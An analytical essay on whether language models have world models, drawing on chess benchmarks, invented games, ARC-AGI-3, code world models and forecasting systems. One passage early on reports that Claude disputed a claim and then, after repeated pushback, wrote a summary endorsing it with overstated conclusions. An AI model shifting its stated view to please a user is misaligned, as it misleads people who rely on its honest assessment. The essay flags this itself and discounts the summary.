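A model can make few illegal moves and still play badly. GPT-5 at its medium setting made no illegal moves in 22 games on ChessBenchLLM, but its rating is only 1085. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated far higher, although it plays an illegal move about once in 55 attempts.

Rates of legal play look better per move than per game. If 99.7% of a model's moves are legal and errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about 11% of games in which it makes 40 moves. That share rises to 18% if 99.5% of moves are legal, as with GPT-6 Astra, and to about half if 98.2% are.

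The site's ratings don't separate the two problems, because forfeited games count as losses. Its random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves seldom lead to checkmate, even against another random player, so most of these wins must be forfeits by language models that broke the rules twice. ChessBenchLLM lists two games from 5 March 2026 between the random mover and Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting. Claude won one by checkmate in 19 moves and had forfeited the other for illegal moves by move 16.

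The claim that even the best model forfeits up to 8.5% of its games this way comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of results from ChessBench, a separate but similarly named benchmark. Anthropic's Claude wrote the summary in July 2026. The blogger jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, says Claude first disputed that language models fall short of competent human players, then wrote the summary in support of that view after repeated pushback. The summary's strong conclusions are therefore weak evidence on their own, but its numbers can be checked against each other.

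*ChessBench* calculates a score by multiplying the share of moves that are legal, $m$, by the share of games without any illegal move, $g$. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915. Since $m$ can't exceed 1, $g$ must be at least 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. If the games were of similar length, $m$ can't be smaller than $g$, because every move in a game without illegal moves is legal. So $g^2 \le 0.915$, which means that at least 4.3% of games contained an illegal move. The 8.5% is an upper limit derived from *ChessBench*'s formula, not a count of forfeits.

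ChessBench rates Gemini 3.1 Pro highest, at 1149, ahead of GPT-5.4. Gemini's score of 0.810 implies illegal moves in 10% to 19% of games. This is close to the result from ChessBenchLLM, where 99.5% to 99.7% of Gemini's moves were legal, depending on the setting, which implies illegal moves in 11% to 18% of 40-move games. The two benchmarks disagree widely on playing strength. ChessBench ranks GPT-5.5 second, 30 points behind Gemini, while ChessBenchLLM puts it about level with a player that moves at random.

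Competent human players do sometimes make illegal moves, and FIDE has a rule for handling them, so Claude's summary goes too far in saying that none do. But players of about Gemini's strength rarely make them, and certainly not in one game out of every six or ten. Chess engines never make them, because they check every move against the coded rules.

### What changes the score

The amount of written reasoning makes more difference than almost anything else. ChessBenchLLM tested Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from December 2025, at four settings with the same information about the board:

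| Reasoning | Rating | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 328 | 20 | 92.4% |
| low | 649 | 36 | 94.6% |
| medium | 1866 | 27 | 97.9% |
| high | 1755 | 18 | 98.3% |

The model gained more than 1,500 points between the minimal and medium reasoning settings, and its illegal attempts fell from one in 13 to one in 48. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking, attributes such play to pattern recognition and "intuition". If that were the whole explanation, writing more would help little once the model had recognised the pattern. The gain fits better with the model using its text to work through moves and positions, though it doesn't prove that the written comparisons determine the choice. Not every model keeps improving with more reasoning. GPT-5.5 rose from 103 without reasoning to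 523 at the low setting, then improved no further.

*ChessBench* reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary treats this as the decisive evidence that the model has no adequate picture of the board. Both figures are odd. On ChessBenchLLM, versions of Claude Opus made 85% to 99% of their moves legally without a list, so the 8% must come from very different conditions or a different way of counting. A model that is given the list only has to copy an entry from it, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have had a cause unrelated to the board, such as the format of the model's answers. The same cause could also partly explain why the rate without the list was so low.

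In Kolasani and colleagues' experiments, language models could retrieve a list of legal moves at every turn, but most still failed to beat a random opponent consistently. Such a list is of limited help because the model must still choose a good move from it.

Bhaskar and colleagues, Epoch AI and ChessBenchLLM all give the model the current position before every move, so it is harder to tell how much the position itself helps. The closest thing to a test without it comes from Harang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o mostly failed to write out the board after long games. But GPT-4o doesn't reason at length, so its failure is weak evidence about Gemini 4 Carbon.

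### Which of the critics' examples still hold

The best language models no longer fit Marcus's 2025 argument that models play the opening from memory and play badly once memory runs out. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a sound move 89% of the time in ordinary positions from human games. Memorized openings can't account for this, because a player rated around 2200 spends most of the game in positions that nobody has reached before.

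Marcus's observation about illegal moves holds in a weaker form. The strongest models now break the rules about two to five times in 1,000 moves when they are shown the board and reason at length. A program with the coded rules and stable record that Marcus asks for would make none of these errors. One would expect them from a system that tracks the game well most of the time.

Kreinin's model lost track of the pieces by move 9 in a conversation where it saw only the moves. The new rankings don't include a repeat of his experiment, so they can't refute his result. But the written lines that Bhaskar and colleagues scored are evidence against his more general claim that language models learn to follow the board only by accident, if at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol carried a position forward through several moves of their own without a mistake about two times in three. How well they can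 do this over 40 moves without a board is still unknown.

Both critics chose chess because every large model was trained on a great deal of text about it. Good chess play is therefore compatible with their view that language models depend on their training text. Games that appear nowhere in that text are a stronger test of that view.

### A game invented for the test

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* introduced such a game, FLUX, in May 2026. The game starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. Two players take turns picking one number and either doubling it or halving it, rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker moves first and wins if only one number is left. The Amplifier wins as soon as the sum exceeds 20. If neither player has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

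A language model first turned the written rules into a program that simulated the game exactly. A separate learning program, with no language model in it, then played 30,000 practice games on this simulator and recorded how well each move worked in each state. Its opponents were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the rules in words and the current row as a table at every turn. Each model played 100 games in each role. The trained program won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. The remaining 10% are listed as invalid moves. It isn't clear how those games ended, because the description of the method says that a random legal move replaced every invalid one, so each game should still have had a winner.

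The study attributes the gap to the lack of a persistent internal state that the model updates with a transition function. But the prompt showed the models the state every turn, so they didn't have to remember it. When a model playing the Shrinker doubled a large number and pushed the sum past 20, it had failed to add up five or fewer numbers that were in the prompt.

The game also needs less planning than the study suggests. Suppose the Amplifier simply doubles the largest number every time:

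| Move | Row afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinker removes a 1 | 2 3 1 2 | 8 |
| Amplifier doubles the 3 | 2 6 1 2 | 11 |
| Shrinker removes the other 1 | 2 6 2 | 10 |
| Amplifier doubles the 6 | 2 12 2 | 16 |
| Shrinker halves the 12 | 2 6 2 | 10 |

If the Shrinker does anything else on the last move, the Amplifier doubles the 12 and wins. So the last two moves repeat until move 15, when three numbers remain and the Amplifier wins. The Shrinker's other first moves don't seem to help either.

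In the study, a simple handwritten Amplifier that looks only one move ahead won all 1,000 of its games against the trained Shrinker, while an Amplifier that moved at random won 10.5%. The three language models, playing the same role against the same Shrinker, won 10% to 16%, hardly better than chance. They played badly, but a lack of experience with an explicit model of the game can't be the reason, because the handwritten player had no such experience either and still beat the Shrinker, which did.

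*Why We Need World Models for AGI* presents FLUX as an illustration and warns that one simple game can't support a general claim about language models. The choice of models further limits what the FLUX results can show. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and several versions of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o also rate below a player that chooses moves at random on ChessBenchLLM.

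### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from March 2026, the player doesn't get the rules. It has to act, observe what changes, and work out how the game responds and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to testing for what Sutton means by a world model, because success depends on predicting the results of actions and no text describes the answer.

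The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026):

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the test. It passes on what happens in the game, returns the model's actions, and determines what earlier text the model can still use. Access to earlier text matters in a long game, where a model may discover a rule early and need it much later. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses the score from that harness, 62.7%, to compare models. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text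 available to its models. The two scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress over time.

The gap matters for the argument about world models. If OpenAI's features only store, condense and retrieve what the model has written, then GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of nearly all these games, and many of its failures on the standard harness came from losing what it had already learned. Futuhi and Sturtevant's small planning models succeeded in a similar way, with a surrounding program storing text and the model doing everything else. On this reading, Marcus is right that language models lack a stable record of their own, but a plain store of text supplies much of what they lack. A critic could fairly answer that the system that scored 99.9% is then more than a language model.

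GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 also don't show how it solves the games. It may form something like a transition function for each new game, or it may have had enough practice on similar games to recognise the type. Skill at these games is largely separate from skill at chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats nearly every other language model at chess and is rated about 180 points above GPT-6 Astra on ChessBenchLLM, but it scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

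## What a language model gains from an explicit model

Developers can supply the parts a language model lacks instead of waiting for training to produce them. They can have the model write a program that applies the rules exactly, or connect it to a chess network that already judges positions well. Which tasks improve, and by how much, gives some indication of which parts were missing.

### A language model that writes the rules as a program

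Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program for each game before any play began. The model received the rules in words and the records of five games with random moves, and had to fill in a fixed set of Python functions. Take a game with five stones, in which two players take turns removing one or two and whoever takes the last stone wins. The program could look like this:

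```python
def legal_actions(state):
    return [n for n in (1, 2) if n <= state["stones"]]

def apply_action(state, n):
    return {"stones": state["stones"] - n,
            "player": 1 - state["player"]}

def is_over(state):
    return state["stones"] == 0

def rewards(state):          # for player 0 and player 1
    if not is_over(state):
        return [0, 0]
    return [-1, 1] if state["player"] == 0 else [1, -1]
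```

These functions contain the rules but no advice on how to play. A search that uses them will find that the first player should take two stones. That leaves three, and whatever the opponent takes, the first player can take the rest. In the experiments, an ordinary tree search ran 1,000 simulations before each move, without using the language model. The search usually scored a new position by playing the game to its end ten times with random moves.

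If the model leaves out the condition `if n <= state["stones"]`, the program will return two legal moves for a position with a single stone, where the record of a sample game lists only one. Lehrach and colleagues turned every move in the sample games into tests that compared the program's next state, legal moves and rewards with the record. When a test failed, the system sent the error message back to the model, which rewrote the code. The system kept several versions and mostly revised those that had passed many tests or been revised few times. It stopped when a version passed every test or when it reached the limit of about 500 calls to the model.

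On 10,000 new transitions, the programs were always right in four of the five games without hidden information and right 99.9% of the time in the fifth, backgammon. Two of those four were invented games that Gemini could not have seen in training: tic-tac-toe on a larger board and a small chess variant with infantry, cavalry and generals. The program for the chess variant took about five calls to Gemini.

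Gemini 2.5 Pro also played by choosing moves directly, given the same rules and sample games, against the search that used its own programs. They played each game 200 times. A player received no list of legal moves and forfeited if it gave no valid move in time.

| Game | Hidden information | Result for the written program | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
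| Connect Four | no | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | no | 200 wins | 200 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | no | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Small chess variant (new) | no | 200 wins | 189 |
| Bargaining | yes | higher average payoff | 1 |
| Leduc poker | yes | higher average payoff, large variation | 0 |
| Gin rummy | yes | higher average payoff | 199 |
| Quadranto (new) | yes | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
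| Hand of war (new) | yes | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues summarise this as matching or beating Gemini in nine of ten games. The forfeits show that the program helped in two ways. In backgammon, gin rummy and the chess variant, it mainly had to produce valid moves, because Gemini almost never finished a game without forfeiting. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon, which suggests a systematic problem, perhaps with the notation for moves. In Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe, Gemini's moves were nearly always valid but it still lost most games, so the program's advantage there came from search.

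The result in gin rummy means little. Scoring a hand takes several steps, and after 500 calls the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong. It beat Gemini because Gemini forfeited first, and it did slightly worse than a player that chose moves at random. In Hand of war, the program forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost.

A later experiment by members of the same team isolates the gain from playing only legal moves. In Kaggle's chess competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses had come from illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had this model write only a function that checks whether a move is legal. After an average of 14.5 rounds of revision (64 for chess), the functions made no mistakes in test runs of 145 games. During play, the model proposed a move and tried again if the function rejected it. With its checker and no search,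 Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

### Hidden cards

Search is harder when a player can't see the whole state. With a deck of jack, queen and king, a player who holds the king knows only that the opponent has the jack or the queen. The search has to start from both possibilities, so Lehrach and colleagues also had Gemini write a function that invents a complete history of the game, including the dealt cards. To test it, they ran the invented history through the written rules and checked that the player would have seen what it actually saw. This test shows that the history is possible, but not that the function produces likely histories more often than unlikely ones.

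At first, the sample games revealed everybody's cards afterwards. A harder version never revealed them, so the only tests left were whether invented histories reproduced the observations and whether random games finished without crashing. The share of invented histories that passed in new Bargaining games fell from 100% to 67%. The system still did at least as well as Gemini in Bargaining, Leduc poker and Quadranto.

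Researchers in 2026 have tried to reduce the resources and revealed information this requires. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that writes such programs from a few records of observations, actions and rewards, without seeing the hidden states. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 games to write game programs. They tested its code without a reference version of the game. One test runs 100 random games and checks, for example, that the same move in the same state always has the same result. Another uses about five short scenarios that a larger model derived from the written rules. Training improved the small model, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

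### Rules that the tests miss

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong about something that matters. The backgammon program may be an example. It was 99.9% accurate, but in Lehrach and colleagues' results it won only 15 of 200 games against the same search using the correct rules. They nevertheless describe the two as about equally good, and the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear.

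Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this problem deliberately. He took the small chess variant and added a rule: if the game reaches 100 moves, counting both players', the side with more pieces wins. This decides only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually lose their general sooner, but about half of the games between players that search. If the rule decides a share $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ sample games never show it is

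$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and 40 games, this is 36%. In that case, a program without the rule passes every test. In 2,400 games, a search without the rule scored 40.4% against a search with it, while two searches with the rule split the points almost evenly. The program without the rule was right about more than 98% of the states it visited during play, but its few errors were in the positions that decided games.

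More examples of the rule didn't help. When the written rules included it, a GPT-5.4 model put it into the program at the first attempt. When they left it out, neither of the two models that Aguilar Martín tried discovered it, even with 54 real examples and 12 rounds of revision. In a separate test with 200 sample games, where the chance that the rule never came up was below 1%, all 40 programs lacked it. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules rather than infer them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) found a similar gap for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its program was always right when the model was given the rules in words, and right 43% of the time when the model had to infer them from examples. The study reports that stronger models didn't close the gap.

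But language models can sometimes infer rules when they can experiment. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the interactive games that come without instructions. The model wrote a Python program of how each game seemed to work, checked it by replaying past actions, simplified the code, and used it to plan its next actions. It completed 15 of the 25 public games, with an average score of 58%. The foundation's ranking uses other games, so its scores aren't directly comparable with this one. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can try an action just to see what it does, whereas Aguilar Martín's models had a fixed set of examples and a written description of the game that they may have relied on too much.

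*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that maintaining a program takes time and memory, and that planning with a wrong program can mislead the agent. The replay test can't prevent this, because it covers only what has already happened.

### Queen, a language model that reads a chess engine

Bhaskar and colleagues rated the chess-and-language model Queen at 2697. Queen gets its representation of the position from Leela, which has 240 million parameters. Leela passes this information to a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess.

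The connection consists of 16 new layers placed between the language model's own. In simplified form, each one computes

$$d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} w_s v_s$$

Here $d$ is the language model's activation for the current token, and $v_s$ comes from Leela's activations for square $s$. The weights $w_s$ add up to 1 and depend on the text so far, so the model can draw mostly on h4 while it writes about h4. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so Leela has no effect on the language model at first, and training gradually increases its influence.

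Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection on questions that an ordinary program could answer, while leaving both networks unchanged:

| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| The present board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Present moves | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| A future board | After the bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
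| Future moves | After the pawn goes to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

The questions about the future involved sequences of one to eight moves, but Leela processed only the current position. The language model therefore learned to apply the transition function itself, once it had a good representation of the starting position.

The model still had to learn to analyse a position. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 15,000 example analyses for about $650, and the researchers kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal, sound move. Training on these produced a first version rated 1782. The researchers then ran seven rounds of what they call search distillation, which applies the idea behind minimax to text.

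In each round, the model suggests three moves, an ordinary program plays each of them, and the model analyses the three resulting positions. If one of these analyses contains a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position. Otherwise, another language model combines the three into a new analysis of the original position, which explains why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. The new analysis becomes training data if its main line is better than the old one. Over the seven rounds, the model's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each rating is based on 32 games, so the drop in the fifth round may be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be.

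Unlike AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games, Queen depends on Stockfish. Stockfish detects the mistakes, supplies a good move when all three suggestions are bad, selects which analyses to keep, and replaces the model's numerical evaluations with its own.

GPT-5.6 Sol turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, a search program produced the first examples by filling in sentence templates with features like those in Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for Queen at the same point.

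### What removing the engine shows

Bhaskar and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. They did this only for the first version, because the later rounds require a lot of resources.

| First version | Rating | Puzzles with a sound first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces in place of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela, but without the four stages of questions | 514 | 1.3% |

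The calculation assigns a floor of 514 to any model that loses all its games. The two reduced versions may therefore differ in strength, and the drop from removing Leela may not be exactly 1,268 points. C1-4B, another small language model trained on chess, also lost all 32 of its games and got 514, although it found a sound first move in 43% of the puzzles.

The version without Leela still had the state of the game, because it received the whole position in writing ("White King: e1" and so on). It also went through the same four stages of questions. It lacked Leela's processing of the position, which includes information about threats, good moves and likely continuations. The written position alone wasn't enough, and neither was Leela's information when the language model hadn't learned to read it.

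The test also doesn't show that a language model needs an engine network to play well. Schultz and colleagues' model took the position as text and reached a rating of 2923 without search, after training on a huge number of positions with Stockfish's scores. The first version of Queen was trained on fewer than 9,000 analyses. With so little training, adding a network already trained on chess makes a large difference, and nobody has tested whether the version without it would catch up over seven rounds.

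Queen could also be copying Leela's preferred move and adding an explanation afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen chose a different move from Leela in 54% of them. This is weak evidence against copying, because an imprecise copy would also differ often when several moves are about equally good.

Queen's advantage on the puzzles seems to be greatest on the first move, where it relies most directly on Leela. Leela evaluates the position on the board, while the language model has to work out the later ones. Queen found a sound first move in 91.6% of the puzzles, nine percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave a whole line without a mistake in 68.8%, only two points more. After a sound first move, Queen completed its line without a mistake 75% of the time and Gemini 81%, though each model chose how long to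 make its lines. Queen's explanations also have more conceptual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2.8 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.6, though the gap may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

### Whether the program counts as the model's own

Critics can take this as confirmation that language models lack a world model and play well only after somebody supplies one. Lou and colleagues describe a disconnect between a model's "apparent understanding of the game" and its ability to follow the rules. The opposing view is that a system that can write and test a correct program for an unfamiliar game already understands the rules in the sense that matters.

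The small chess variant best supports the second view. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program for it that made no errors in the test, then forfeited 189 of 200 games when it had to choose the moves itself. Ignorance of the rules can't explain the forfeits, because the same model had just written them correctly as code. Code applies a rule the same way every time, whereas the model has to apply it afresh at each move and sometimes fails.

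Writing the program also meets the highest standard on Andreas' scale, which requires a model that can be used to work out what would happen if the rules were different. A language model that can write the rules of chess as code can change the line for how bishops move and run the program to see the consequences.

Aguilar Martín's results limit what we can conclude from this. Turning a written rule into code shows that a model understands the description, but his models missed a simple regularity that many people would probably spot in 54 examples. Sutton asks for a model of the results of actions that is learned from experience, and a program translated from a rulebook isn't learned that way. The programs that GPT-5.5 wrote for ARC-AGI-3 come much closer, since nobody told it the rules and it revised its code when predictions failed.

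It also matters whether the language model or the program it wrote is playing. In the experiments by Lehrach and colleagues, the running program holds the current position and every position the search imagines, and the language model could be switched off. Lou and colleagues went further and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for 16 one-player games. Without a language model involved in play, these averaged 0.87, slightly above the 0.84 of GPT-5.2 reasoning at length. The people who programmed Deep Blue knew the rules of chess perfectly but couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves. Similarly, a correct program is good evidence that its author knows the transition function, but little evidence of whether the author can evaluate a position or search.

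In Queen, by contrast, the language model chooses the move and follows the position forward in its own text, while Leela provides most of the judgement about the current position. Neither system supports the claim that language models can't represent how actions change a state, since Gemini wrote that knowledge as code and Queen's language model learned to apply it with few errors. The language models gained most from exact repetition, search, and evaluations that another system's search or game results had already corrected.

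## What carries over from games to the world outside them

Gemini 2.5 Pro could write an exact program for a small chess variant because the game has exact rules, which most situations people want to reason about lack. In chess, the complete state is also known, a simulator can play out any line with very little computation, and nobody disputes the result. Someone deciding whether to change jobs doesn't know the new employer's plans, has no exact rules for predicting what will follow if they accept, and can't try the job many times first. Even afterwards, their friends may disagree about whether they made the right decision.

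Programs that search depend on these conditions even more than language models do. Stockfish can't evaluate the job offer, because nobody can write the decision's state or transition function as code. AlphaZero could learn a new evaluation from results, but it played 44 million games to learn chess. If each trial took a day, that would be about 120,000 years. MuZero would have the same problem, and it also needs the true state as input before every real move.

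So the advantage of an explicit model in chess doesn't automatically carry over to other decisions. Engineers have good simulators for some things, such as aircraft and the weather, but for most everyday decisions no accurate model exists. Tasks differ in how much of what chess supplies they offer:

| Task | Complete state | Known rules | Cheap repeated trials | Clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
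| Chess | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Translating a program into another language | yes | yes | yes | mostly, through tests |
| Buying something online | no | partly | until the purchase | mostly |
| Moving a cup with a robot arm | no | roughly | slow | yes |
| Forecasting an election | no | no | no | yes, but late |

### Predicting what an action will do

In text environments, unlike board games, an agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and a program describes what happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested whether language models could replace the program. The model had to act as a transition function in words, using the exchange so far and the agent's next action to write the environment's reply and indicate whether the task was complete.

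The researchers tested some models with only a prompt and trained two small ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 40,000 recorded episodes per environment (70,000 for the shop). The table shows the share of replies that exactly matched the real reply.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
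| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |

The trained Llama model scored within two percentage points of Qwen everywhere. The TextWorld figures are lower bounds, because a correct description that is worded differently counts as wrong. Wording probably also explains part of the gap between prompted and trained models. Without examples, GPT-5 matched only 35% of the household replies, fewer than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Three examples raised its score to 67%, probably because they showed the expected wording.

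The model also scored near-perfectly only in the two environments where it received a full description of the starting state. In TextWorld and WebShop, it had to infer the missing details. So it did best on the tasks that most resemble a game.

Small error rates add up over many steps, as in a long chess game. If errors are independent, 77% accuracy per step gives only a 7% chance of getting ten steps in a row right, while 99.9% gives about 99%. Li, Wang and colleagues tested longer sequences by letting agents act inside the trained model's simulation and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start. With the Qwen simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but 0.67 for shopping.

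The shop is harder to simulate because the simulator has to make up the products that a search returns, and an agent may choose one that the real shop doesn't sell. GPT-4o completed 29% of its shopping tasks in the real environment and 17% when it replayed actions from the simulation. Starting the simulation with real search results closed nearly all of this gap, because the model had learned how the shop works but lacked information about its stock.

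The choice of training episodes also mattered, as it did for the taxi models. In the science environment, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which tends to do things that GPT-4o wouldn't. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81.

A simulator is useful for decisions if it can catch a mistake in advance. In tests on WebShop, where a purchase ends the task, agents simulated the purchase first and bought only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%. GPT-5 went from 51% to 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 62%, gains that may be due to chance. Allowing more checks often didn't help further. Long runs of checks change the agent's input, and therefore its behaviour.

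In a household or a shop with fixed software, the same action in the same state has the same result, but people are less predictable. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict next states in ALFWorld and in τ² Bench, where the next state can be a user's reply. On 512 new examples from each, training raised accuracy from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ² Bench. Before predicting a reply, the trained model wrote out several that the user might give, much as a poker player considers several hands an opponent might hold.

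These models meet Sutton's requirements for a world model in one respect, because they predict what follows an action and training corrects those predictions against what actually followed. But they don't keep learning during use, and most of what they learned to imitate was itself a program.

### Simulating video and physical scenes

Text leaves out most of what a robot needs to know, such as how a cup slips when gripped too loosely. Researchers are therefore training simulators on video and on records of physical actions. They use the term "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* lists models of how states change, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict future observations and actions together. These serve different purposes, so we can infer little about one kind from evidence about another.

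The survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), *World Models*, describes what the best-known systems have achieved:

| System | What it produces | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | only the quantities needed for planning | superhuman play in several games |
| Dreamer | sequences of internal states | agents that learn complex behaviour entirely from imagined sequences |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | predictions of abstract representations | use in planning for robots |
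| Genie (DeepMind) | interactive environments | scenes that respond to actions |
| Sora (OpenAI) | video | long-running debate about whether it is a world model at all |

MuZero and Dreamer have the clearest planning results, and neither needs to generate realistic images to plan. A planner needs a simulator that takes an action as input and correctly predicts the important consequences, such as whether a cup falls off a table. The simulator doesn't need to get the table's wood grain right. A realistic video is weak evidence that a model can be used for planning, because the video can still show the wrong outcome for the action a robot is about to take.

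Planning also makes a simulator's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a robot's simulator sometimes lets the gripper pass through a cup. A planner that compares thousands of movements will tend to find those that exploit this error, since they look fastest. Minimax has the same weakness when it carries the largest errors in an evaluation to the top of the tree. Zidan and colleagues list accumulating errors and the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's persistent problems. They add that researchers evaluate these systems in too many different ways, which makes them hard to rank.

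LeCun's proposed planner would need a simulator of this kind to work well across many physical tasks. The survey also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and language have turned out easier for machines than the movement and perception that animals manage without effort. If that holds, Stockfish's strength and a language model's progress at chess are little evidence of who will build a good household robot.

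### Forecasting as evaluation

The nearest equivalent of scoring a chess position is forecasting, which means giving the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Forecasting systems usually combine a general-purpose language model with a program that guides it through research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander tried one from the startup FutureSearch. He asked how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system had read 16 websites after two minutes, and after five it answered 7%. Its main reason was that several steps all had to succeed: scientists would have to deal with more than 200 viruses, get a product approved, and persuade people to use it against a mild illness.

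Forecasters often score such answers with the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If infections don't halve, the system will score 0.07², or about 0.005. If they do, it will score 0.93², or about 0.865. Someone who answers 50% gets 0.25 either way.

A single Brier score shows little, because events with a probability of 7% do sometimes happen. Over many questions, stating the true probability gives the best average score. If the true probability is 7%, answering 7% gives an average of 0.065, compared with 0.070 for answering 0% and 0.082 for answering 20%. AlphaZero's evaluation is trained with the same kind of loss, $(z - v)^2$, so a forecaster trained to lower its Brier score is also learning an evaluation from results.

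Results are harder to get outside a game. The question of whether cold infections in the United States will halve by 2040 can't be settled before then unless they halve sooner. According to the system's output, the country also has no routine count of colds, so people may never agree on the answer.

Developers can test a system's forecasts without waiting for events to happen by using questions whose answers are already known. They give the system only information from before the event, ask for a forecast and compare it with what happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how startups then change the system's instructions or sources and rerun it on the same questions, which no person could do without remembering the answers.

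The negative Brier score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If a model makes two attempts at a question, answering 7% and 20%, and the event doesn't happen, the attempts earn −0.005 and −0.040, so training favours the first. However, if the model's original training text contained news of the event, the model could remember the answer and would learn little about forecasting. Each real question also has only one observed outcome, whereas AlphaZero could play any number of games from similar positions.

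Forecasting systems improved quickly in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that people still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI would pass its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions called ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction.

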